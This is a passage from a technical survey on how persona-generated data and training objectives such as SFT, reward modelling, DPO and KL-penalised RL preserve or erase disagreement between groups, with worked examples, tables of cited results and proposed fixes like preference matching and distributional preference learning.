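In blending, the student gives a compromise that few or none of the personas held. Suppose every persona said yes or no, but the student always says "it depends". Its total variation distance from the 69/31 split is ½(0.69 + 0.31 + 1) = 1, the maximum. A reply that explains why some people say yes and others say no is not blending, because it reports both views.

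In compression, the student's answers differ between personas in the right direction but by too little. For example, it answers yes 75% of the time as group A and 60% as group B, a gap of 15 points, while the gap in the data was 70 points.

In caricature, the student's answers differ too much between groups. It always answers yes as group A and never as group B, so its answers leave out the dissenters in both groups.

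The overall figures below combine the answers for the two groups in the developer's 70:30 ratio.

| | Yes as group A | Yes as group B | Yes overall | Distance from 69/31 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona data | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0 | 70 points |
| Mode collapse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Blending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Compression | 75% | 60% | 70.5% | 0.015 | 15 points |
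| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.01 | 100 points |

The same training can cause different failures on different questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models how often they attended religious services, the answers concentrated heavily on the most common human answer, which 39% of people gave. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, most people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. This is close to blending because that answer is a cautious one near the middle of the scale, although some people do hold that view.

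### Why an overall score misses two of them

Compression and caricature both produce an overall share within 1.5 points of the true one, because the errors for the two groups nearly cancel out. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes three hypothetical models that match a population's overall answers exactly, although one erases the differences between groups, another exaggerates them and the third assigns them to the wrong groups.

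A simple safeguard is to report the largest error for any group next to the overall error, as *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) does for simulated votes. The compressing student is off by 1.5 points overall but by 40 points for group B, and the caricaturing student is off by 1 point overall but by 20 points for group B.

Checking each group separately works here because the groups are so far apart. If real groups differ only slightly, a model can erase the differences with almost no effect on its score. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, showed this by moving each country's real survey answers towards the average of all the countries. Removing the differences completely added an error only 9.3% as large as the typical error of the language models they tested on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% as large on a personality test.

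The same problem can make a model look accurate when it has learned little about groups. Da Silva and colleagues compared models that answered as different groups with a baseline that ignored the groups and always gave the average answers. The baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 comparisons.

### Telling the failures apart

To detect blending, a developer has to let the student answer freely and count the replies that take a position no persona took. A forced choice between yes and no would hide blending, because the student could not answer "it depends".

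Mode collapse shows up when the developer asks the question repeatedly without a persona and one answer displaces the others. Skobelev and colleagues measure it by dividing the probability that two of the student's answers agree by the probability that two answers from the data agree. A ratio above 1 means the student's answers vary too little. In the running example, two randomly chosen answers from the data agree with probability 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. A student that always answers yes agrees with itself with probability 1, so the ratio is about 1.75. A student that always answers "it depends" has the same ratio, so the check for new positions is also necessary. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove success, since a student that answers yes 31% of the time and no 69% of the time would also score 1.

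The ratio of the student's gap to the gap in the data distinguishes compression from caricature. It is 15/70 = 0.21 for the compressing student and 100/70 = 1.43 for the caricaturing one. A developer needs roughly 75 replies per group to tell the compressing student from one that ignores the persona, because with fewer replies a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Da Silva and colleagues extend the ratio to many groups by taking the median distance between pairs of groups. Chae and colleagues instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so their percentages move further from 100% for the same change. When they shrank the differences between countries by 20%, their score fell to 62%, and when they enlarged them by 50%, it rose above 230%. A score of 62% on their measure can therefore describe the same amount of compression as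 0.8 on a simple ratio of gaps. Da Silva and colleagues also advise against comparing a ratio from token probabilities with one from sampled answers.

The ratio shows the size of a gap but not its direction. If group A said yes 90% of the time in the data and group B 20%, a student that swapped the two rates would still score exactly 1. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Comparing the student's answers as each group with that group's own data reveals the reversal. With more groups, da Silva and colleagues also check whether the groups most alike in the survey are the most alike in the model.

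For longer replies, which have no yes or no to count, *CoMPosT* (2023) defines caricature as an exaggerated account of the persona instead of a meaningful response to the topic. For example, a group B persona might talk about its identity whatever the question. The paper found that GPT-4 was more prone to caricature when it simulated political groups and marginalised racial or ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

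### A student that keeps the mixture without the labels

A student trained on the stripped version of the running example might answer yes 69% of the time and no 31% of the time when the prompt has no persona. This would not be averaging in the harmful sense, because every reply would be a view that at least 310 personas held, and the minority's answer would appear as often as it did in the data.

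The student may still be unable to say who holds which view, because the personas were removed from its training examples. If it says yes 69% of the time whichever group it is asked to answer as, its gap ratio is 0. This failure matters to a user who wants to know what group B thinks, but not to a researcher who needs only the overall split. The student may avoid it if it learned about real groups in pre-training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that models have learned about varied values, and that the problem is their default behaviour.

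Missing labels also affect the correlation between answers to different questions. Suppose each group splits on a second question exactly as it does on assisted dying, and that within a group the two answers are unrelated. The share of personas who say yes to both is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2², or about 58%. A student that answers each question separately, with the correct 69% share, says yes to both only 0.69², or about 48%, of the time. The student matches the share of yes answers on each question but loses the tendency of the same people to say yes to both.

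*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of error in real models by comparing a model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from different demographic groups with one given only persona prompts. The fine-tuned model came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but the prompted model was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together. Neither came close to the pattern in the human data.

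## How much disagreement persona-generated data contains

A student model can't learn a difference between personas that doesn't appear in the teacher's answers. If the teacher in the running example had generated yes for all 1,000 personas, no label or training objective could identify the 310 that should have received a no. Using many personas doesn't guarantee disagreement either, since a billion descriptions can still produce only a handful of opinions.

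The teacher's answers can already show compression or caricature before any student trains on them.

### What happens as descriptions get longer

Developers often try to make personas more realistic by adding detail. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested whether detail also makes personas more distinct. They started with personas that gave only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background, one at a time. A model answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes as each persona. For each persona, they averaged the model's last-layer activations (the numbers from which it computes the next word) across its answers into one vector, then calculated the average distance between all pairs of vectors.

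They report the percentage by which that distance falls from the simplest personas to the richest, and they call this fall persona manifold collapse. For the instruction-tuned Qwen-72B, the fall is 1 − 5.90/14.38, or 59%.

| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
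| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the collapse worse. The percentages support that, but the distances suggest a milder reading. With short personas, distances are much larger in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models, but with rich personas they are about the same. If distances can be compared between a base model and its tuned version, a developer who uses rich personas loses little by choosing the tuned version as the teacher. Most of the extra separation in the tuned version disappears at the first step. Adding education alone cut the distance in the tuned Qwen-72B from 14.38 to 7.55.

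Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and rewrote the personas at lengths from 15 to 2,050 tokens, the distance in Qwen-72B stayed between 13.1 and 15.4. They suspect the attributes interfere with one another. The personas that developers use to make training data are also close together. In Qwen-72B, the average distance was 6.84 for PersonaHub and 5.25 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, both less than half the 14.38 for age and gender alone.

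The vectors also reflect tone, vocabulary and subject matter, and averaging over many questions can hide opposite answers to one of them, so a 59% fall doesn't mean 59% less disagreement. The researchers therefore also compared the models' answers with people's. They measured how much pairs of real groups disagreed and checked whether the model's answers differed most for the pairs that disagreed most. The correlation would be close to 1 for a teacher model that reproduced the human pattern of disagreement. It ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 on survey questions about politics and society, and from −0.30 to 0.09 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

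That is a poor result, but the test was hard. It used only the pairs that disagreed most, and a correlation is usually weaker when every case comes from one end of the range. It also defined groups by up to four attributes at once, so some groups probably had few members, and some of the largest disagreements may be sampling error. The result is better evidence that models misjudge which groups disagree most, among those that disagree a lot, than that they can't tell these groups from similar ones.

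Some combinations of attributes were much more stable than others. On Qwen-72B, personas built from the most stable combinations were 15.78 apart, against 5.88 for the least stable. Education with gender worked well on the political questions, while political identity with income worked badly. But political identity with gender worked well on the moral dilemmas, so a developer would have to test attributes on the questions the training data will cover rather than rely on a fixed list.

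### Which details widen the range of opinions

Activations are an indirect measure of opinion. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, measured the opinions in the answers themselves. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had put to chatbots, first with no persona and then as 20 invented Americans at four levels of detail. One language model split the answers into separate opinions, and another turned each opinion into a vector so that Yao could measure how far apart the opinions were on average. These are the figures for three of the seven models, where 0 would mean that all the opinions were the same:

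| What the persona contains | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.598 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| Occupation, in one sentence | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.610 |
| Also name, age, race, gender and location | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.580 |
| Also education, income, marital status, religion and politics | 0.676 | 0.701 | 0.589 |
| Also a life story of about 150 words | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.597 |

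Depending on the model, a single sentence about occupation produced between half and more than 100% of the increase in spread from the longest persona. Adding basic demographic details then reduced the spread on three models, and the next batch of details, which included religion and politics, changed it by only 0.004 on average. The life story increased it slightly on every model. Simpler methods had little effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004, while the occupation sentence added between 0.028 and 0.085.

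To check the automatic measure, Yao showed people 42 matched pairs of answers, one written with only the occupation and one with the basic demographic details. The raters weren't told which was which. In 84 judgments, they found the occupation-only answer broader 38% of the time, the one with demographic details broader 29% of the time, and the two about equal 32% of the time. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the check only weakly supports the claim that demographic details narrow opinion. It also doesn't test whether using a persona widens opinion.

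Yao recommends adding personas rather than adding detail to existing ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Yao split the 20 most detailed personas into groups of five, between 59% and 82% of one group's kinds of opinion had no close match in another group. But about 29% had no match even when Yao randomly split the answers one model gave without a persona, and the persona groups contained fewer opinions to match, which could raise their unmatched share. On a second measure of how much two sets of opinions add to each other, using different personas did slightly worse than giving the same personas more detail on all six models tested. The number of personas and their level of detail may matter about equally.

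The larger problem is that the distance between opinions doesn't measure disagreement. One of the questions was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Without a persona, a model answered that boys learn to be in charge. With detailed personas, it mentioned traditional fathers and schoolgirls whose classmates call them bossy. The persona answers are more varied and concrete, but they take the same position. A student model trained on them would probably learn to give more varied examples, which is useful, but it might still never argue the other side.

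The amount of disagreement also depends on how a developer collects the answers. Yao counted how many distinct kinds of opinion the models expressed, after adjusting for the number of opinions. The most detailed personas raised that count by 46% when each persona answered once, by 82% when each also answered two neutral follow-up questions, and by only 15% when five personas discussed the question as a group. Under neutral instructions, group discussion therefore removed most of the benefit of personas, even though a developer might expect debate to produce disagreement.

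### Answers that are typical of the group

Neither of these tests shows whether the teacher produces the right amount of disagreement among people who fit the same description, which requires data from real people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) wrote personas for 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, using each person's recorded answers. Every persona listed 31 attributes: country, nine facts about the person's circumstances and 21 personal values, such as the importance of following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the person's own.

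Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the attributes and tested it on respondents not used to fit it. The attributes explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, 69.5% of the variance in Gemini's and 73.1% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's. They call this difference over-determination, because the persona determines the model's answer far more than a person's.

A high share could simply mean that the models' answers varied little, so the researchers also expressed everything in units where the total variance of people's answers to a question is 1.

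| Source | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variation in Gemini's data is close to the human total, but its make-up is almost the reverse. Variation between kinds of person is about three times too large, while variation among people of the same kind is less than a third of the human level. A developer who checked only the total would miss both errors.

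The running example shows how this can happen. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a share p of yes answers has a variance of p(1 − p). The original answers have a total variance of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. The difference between groups A and B accounts for 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.103 of that, and disagreement within the groups accounts for the other 0.111. If the teacher gives each persona its group's typical answer, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. The total variance is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 98% of the original, and the share of yes answers moves only from 69% to 70%, even though the data no longer includes the 70 dissenters in A or the 60 in B.

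A student trained on the labelled version of these data would learn to say yes every time as group A and no every time as group B. The student would match its data exactly, so the training would have worked, but its answers would caricature both groups. A student trained on the stripped version would learn a 70:30 split, which is almost right. Over-determined data may therefore do little harm to a student that only has to match a population's overall answers to one question, but a lot of harm to one that has to answer as particular groups.

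Stripped data can still be wrong in other ways. Each model's average answer was about half a human standard deviation away from the average human answer (0.44 for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini). The models' answers were also clustered too closely. When asked about their interest in politics, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested, compared with only 0.1% of the models' answers. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 88.6% of personas. A student model trained on these data would see almost no evidence that many people don't care about politics.

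The models appear to rely heavily on the persona attribute closest in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce differences in income, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's. For people, country was the best predictor. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced a variation of 1.217 in GPT-5-mini's answers, more than the total variation among people. Two-thirds of it came from the value placed on following rules, although real people who like rules disagree about how to raise children.

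Persona-generated opinions are also more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. Suchecki and Florès measured the number of independent patterns in the 15 answers with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between answers. The ratio is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. A student model trained on whole conversations, with several answers from each persona, may learn correlations between opinions that are much stronger than those among people.

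Personas and models can therefore be too alike on one question and too different on another, which is one way to reconcile this result with persona manifold collapse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues averaged over many questions, most of which matched no attribute in the persona. Suchecki and Florès gave the models 21 values, several of which were close to being answers to the questions.

People's answers contain errors and passing moods, so not all of the 0.808 is real disagreement. But the researchers estimate that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of a typical human answer's variance to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, so identical personas would almost always give the same answer, but GPT-5-mini ran at a temperature of 1 and was even more predictable. The study covers only two models, both from 2025, and one order of attributes, with the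 values placed just before the question. Answers from another teacher model or prompt might depend less on those values.

### What a developer can change before training

Asking the teacher model the same question repeatedly adds little disagreement. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between its repeated answers was 0.098 in human units, only 12% of the variance that the persona leaves unexplained in people. Removing the cues that the model relied on most made its answers more alike and no closer to people's. When the researchers left out the three most influential attributes for each question, the variance that the persona explained fell from 0.427 to 0.230, but the unexplained variance rose only from 0.186 to 0.198.

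A developer could also write opinions into the personas instead of relying on the teacher to produce them. The share of personas given each view could come from a survey or from a model, since the comparison of elicitation methods showed that models are often better at stating what share of a group holds a view than at answering as its members. In group A, 70 of the 700 personas would then include opposition to assisted dying, and the teacher would only have to argue for it. Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL data avoid the problem similarly, by starting from real respondents' answers. A judge that discards answers as out of character will tend to discard those of the dissenters, so the filtering step needs care.

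A developer can also build a persona generator that looks for rare combinations of traits, such as a devout nurse who values personal freedom above all else, instead of drawing the most typical ones. Models respond strongly to attributes that are close in meaning to the question, so a rare combination should change the answer when one of its traits bears on the question, and may have little effect otherwise.

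But looking for rare combinations distorts how common each view is. The running example has four kinds of persona: 630 in A who say yes, 70 in A who say no, 60 in B who say yes and 240 in B who say no. A generator that aimed for equal coverage would produce 250 of each. Both groups would then say yes half the time, and a student trained on the data would learn that the groups don't differ. To avoid this, the developer could weight each example during training by the true count of its kind divided by the generated count, which gives 70/250 = 0.28 for the dissenters in A and 630/250 = 2.52 for the majority there. Equal coverage without weights may still suit a student meant to present every view in one answer.

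For preference data, the developer also has to offer answers that differ in their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that sampling independently from a model did not produce such answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without a persona argues for assisted dying 95% of the time. If a developer samples two answers independently, they will take opposite sides in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. In the other 90.5%, both answers take the same side, so people who disagree about assisted dying can only express a preference about tone or length, and their disagreement goes unrecorded. Sampling four answers raises the chance of seeing both sides to about 19%. Sampling from more models helps little if they all lean the same way, which may be why a single prompt asking for varied answers worked better in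 that study.

The same reasoning applies to synthetic preference data such as PERSONA, in which no pair contrasts two personas' views. A developer could instead show every persona the same two answers, one for a position and one against it, and record which each prefers. The pairs would then contain the disagreement, as long as the teacher doesn't rely on the same group stereotype to choose for each persona.

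## What each training objective does with conflicting answers

Suppose the teacher's answers split as in the running example, with 690 personas saying yes to assisted dying and 310 saying no. Whether the student keeps that split depends partly on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student copies the split exactly, although real training runs often stop short of that point. Preference training has a different optimum, which is close to unanimity at the settings developers normally use.

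### The optimum of supervised fine-tuning

For the stripped version of the data, let q be the probability that the student says yes. Each yes example contributes −log q to the loss and each no example contributes −log(1 − q), so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.69 log q − 0.31 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.69/q + 0.31/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.69, where the loss is 0.619 using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.693 for a student that answers yes half the time and 1.435 for one that answers yes 99% of the time. A student that always answered yes would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to 310 of its training examples.

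The same reasoning covers any number of answers. If p(y) is the share of answer y in the data and q(y) is the student's probability of giving it, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which the student can't change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when q = p, so SFT penalizes both blending and mode collapse. No persona answered "it depends", so any probability the student gives to that answer is taken from answers that personas did give, which raises the loss.

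With labelled data, the loss is lowest when the student matches each group's rate, answering yes 90% of the time as group A and 20% of the time as group B. The average loss is then 0.378, compared with 0.619 for a student that ignores the persona and answers yes 69% of the time for everyone.

With labelled data, every training prompt includes a persona, so the loss doesn't directly constrain how the student answers a prompt without one. The student might say yes 69% of the time, or it might answer as it did before the persona training. A developer who wants the student to follow a persona when given one and otherwise say yes 69% of the time can include every answer twice, once with its persona and once without.

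### Why real students miss the optimum

Suppose a student already says yes 99% of the time before SFT. Each example corrects it in proportion to its error, which is only 0.01 on a yes example and 0.99 on a no example. Nearly all the change therefore comes from the minority's answers, and a student trained on few of them stays close to its original 99%. This may be how too little data flattened the cultural differences in Zhang and colleagues' models.

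Long answers make the problem worse because the loss adds up over every token, and a single sentence may determine which side a 200-word reply on assisted dying takes. The student can cut most of its loss by learning the teacher's vocabulary and layout while barely changing how often it takes each side.

Training for too long causes a different error when each persona appears only once. For any one persona, the loss is lowest when the student gives the recorded answer with certainty. The student learns the 90:10 split for group A only if it treats the group's members alike. A student that memorised all 1,000 descriptions would reproduce each persona's answer almost every time, and its reply to a new member of group A would depend on which memorised persona that member resembles. It couldn't memorise stripped data this way, because all 1,000 prompts are identical.

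Collecting more answers per persona improves estimates only slowly. Ten answers from a persona that says yes 30% of the time give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### How sampling hides a learned spread

Even a student that has reached the optimum can look collapsed to its users. At a temperature of 0.5, a 69% chance of yes becomes 0.69²/(0.69² + 0.31²), or 83%, and greedy decoding turns it into 100%. Many developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share, often 90%. The table shows how often a perfectly trained student says yes when its answer is a single token:

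| Sampling setting | No persona | As group A | As group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 69% | 90% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 83% | 99% | 6% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top-p of 90%, temperature 1 | 69% | 100% | 20% |

Top-p sampling removes the dissenting answers from group A because the yes answer alone reaches the 90% threshold there, but it leaves group B's answers unchanged. A developer would not see these distortions in the student's token probabilities.

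Raising the temperature can undo sharpening on one-token answers, but it works poorly on long ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* illustrates this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained with DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied, but one of the stories broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step.

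### Preference training as a vote

The usual assumption in preference training, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer y has a reward r(y) and that the chance of y beating y′ in a comparison is

P(y beats y′) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

If every persona compares a yes answer with a no answer, 690 pairs favour yes and 310 favour no. The best-fitting rewards then differ by log(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80. So with two answers, the reward model records the split accurately.

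With three or more answers, one reward per answer may not be able to reproduce every comparison, and the reward model has to strike some balance among the personas. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what balance it strikes. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. A stripped persona is hidden context in this sense. They proved that the learned rewards rank the answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule:

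Borda count of y = the average, over the other answers y′, of the share of comparisons that y wins against y′

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for answers drawn from any distribution, weighting each by how often it appears.

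An invented extension of the running example shows how the Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose the personas compare five answers: yes, no, a compromise that allows assisted dying only with a court's approval, and two evasive replies. The 690 yes personas rank yes first, then the compromise, the evasive replies and no. The 310 no personas rank no first and yes last, with the other answers in the same order. Every persona ranks the two evasive replies equally.

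| Answer | Against yes | Against compromise | Against no | Against each evasive reply | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Compromise | 0.31 | – | 0.69 | 1 | 0.75 |
| No | 0.31 | 0.31 | – | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Each evasive reply | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

"Yes" is the first choice of 69% of the personas and beats every other answer head to head. The compromise is nobody's first choice, but it has the highest Borda count and therefore the highest reward. If the developer removes the two evasive replies, which are also nobody's first choice, the normalized Borda count of "yes" stays at 0.69, the compromise's falls to 0.50, and "yes" gets the highest reward.

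*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count, apart from its pull towards the starting model. This is one way that training on conflicting opinions can produce blending. In the paper's example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours the medium length, although the average reward over the three groups is higher for both long and short summaries.

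Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in real opinions. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda winner was the second most negative of the four options, which each group ranked only second or third. A modest change in which options appeared in the comparisons (a total variation distance of 0.2) produced a different winner. They calculated these results from survey shares without training a model, and report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

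The Borda rule doesn't always favour compromises. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example that ranks three strategies on each of three kinds of query. One strategy comes second every time and has the highest total value, but the Borda winner does best on two kinds of query and worst on the third. Whether the rule favours a compromise depends on the other options and on how each group ranks them.

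Comparisons also record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while the low-income minority badly needs the information. A model trained on the pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

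Labelling each comparison with its persona makes the persona an input instead of a hidden variable. The Borda result then applies separately to each persona's comparisons, so the preferences of a persona that answers yes no longer count towards the reward for a persona that answers no.

The theorem applies poorly to the pairs in Castricato and colleagues' PERSONA dataset, because no pair compares two personas' views. If the personas were removed and the pairs pooled, a reward model would learn mainly to score generic answers lower, not whether more personas answered yes or no.

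### Preference collapse

A reward model that records a 69:31 split accurately can still lead to a student that almost always says yes. The reinforcement-learning stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the frozen starting model. Its optimal solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

With a reward gap of 0.80, the odds of yes over no are the starting model's odds multiplied by (0.69/0.31)^(1/β). The result is very sensitive to the coefficient β and to the starting model:

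| Starting model says yes | Student says yes, β = 1 | Student says yes, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 69% | 99.97% |
| 69% of the time | 83% | 99.98% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 99.99% |
| 20% of the time | 36% | 99.87% |

Training reproduces the population's split only if the coefficient is 1 and the starting model favors neither answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the same formula for DPO and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for the coefficient. With such a starting model, a coefficient of 0.1 turns an 80:20 split into 99.9999% to 0.0001%, and a coefficient of 0.01 turns even a 51:49 split into about 98:2.

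In the second row of the table, SFT on the stripped data first teaches the student to say yes 69% of the time, and preference training on the same personas' choices then starts from that student. A careful developer might well choose this pipeline, but it counts the disagreement twice, so the share of yes answers rises to 83% even with a coefficient of 1.

Labels don't prevent this. With a coefficient of 0.1, a student that starts out equally likely to say yes or no and trains on labelled pairs would caricature both groups, saying yes practically every time as group A and practically never as group B. The effect would be milder at a coefficient of 1 if labelled SFT came first, with yes rates of 99% for group A and 6% for group B.

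Sharpening also magnifies the effect of the Borda rule. In the five-answer case above, a fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the compromise about 0.24 higher than yes. With a coefficient of 0.1, a student that starts out equally likely to give each answer would offer the compromise more than 90% of the time, although no persona ranked it first.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They emphasise the starting model more than the coefficient. If the starting model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model does the same, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard divergences doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training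 early reduces it but can't eliminate it, because the optimum itself is biased.

To see how common such lopsided starting points are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the starting model assigned to the replies in each pair. The relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable.

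These measurements probably overstate the loss of opinions. A model's share of yes answers is the total probability of all the texts that argue for yes, and it can give one text a far higher probability than another while still dividing its total probability evenly between yes and no.

### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose optimum would reproduce the reward model's preferences, and proved that it must be essentially −log π(y), which on average is the entropy of the student's own answers. For a choice between yes and no with a reward gap r, the student then maximises

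q × r − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The slope is r − log(q/(1 − q)), which is zero when q/(1 − q) = exp(r). A gap of r = 0.80 gives q = 0.69, regardless of the starting model's preference. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching.

Their plain version of preference matching failed on real text. It removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and most strings of tokens are gibberish that the reward model was never trained to score. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (how surprising its text is to a language model, where lower usually means more natural) of 2,344, against about 7 after standard training. They therefore applied preference matching only to replies that are probable enough under the starting model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

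With this conditional version, average divergence from the reward model's preferences fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. Text quality fell somewhat. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average reply length more than doubled, from 108 to 254. The entropy of the model's output, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the model matched its reward model better. The experiment used general helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it didn't test opinions.

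When there are more than two answers, even perfect preference matching would not make the student give each answer in proportion to how many people rank it first. In the five-answer case, 69% of the personas ranked yes first and 31% ranked no first, but the matched student would offer the compromise about 40% of the time, yes 32%, the two evasive replies 20% combined, and no 8%. An answer's reward depends on how it compares with all the others, so an answer that most people rank last gets a low reward even if a large minority ranks it first.

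*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a more adjustable penalty, Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a pull towards the starting model with weight β, so that for two answers

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Standard training is the special case α = β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a starting model that says yes 80% of the time would become a student that says yes 72% of the time, close to the true 69%.

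In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, quality fell as α approached 1, and the method worked best between the standard setting and full proportionality. The paper's sample stories were generated with α set to twice β. If β is 0.1, that setting turns 69% into about 98%, which is more varied than the result of standard training but still far from the population's split.

Some sharpening is defensible. People who label the same pair in the helpfulness and harmlessness data disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably carelessness or chance. Where it is, favouring the majority makes the labels more accurate. Persona data also contain errors when the teacher misjudges what a persona would choose. The objective treats errors and sincere minority views alike, so the developer has to decide for which questions the model should preserve the proportions of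 answers in the data.

### Objectives that keep groups apart

Other methods change the reward model so that disagreement survives inside it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and minimises

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²))

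for every pair in which answer a beat answer b, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution indicates that people judge the answer differently.

They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness ratings alone and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden conflict. They then scored each reply by the low end of its score distribution. With their best version, the reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 13.4% of the time on prompts designed to elicit harm, down from 25.1%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

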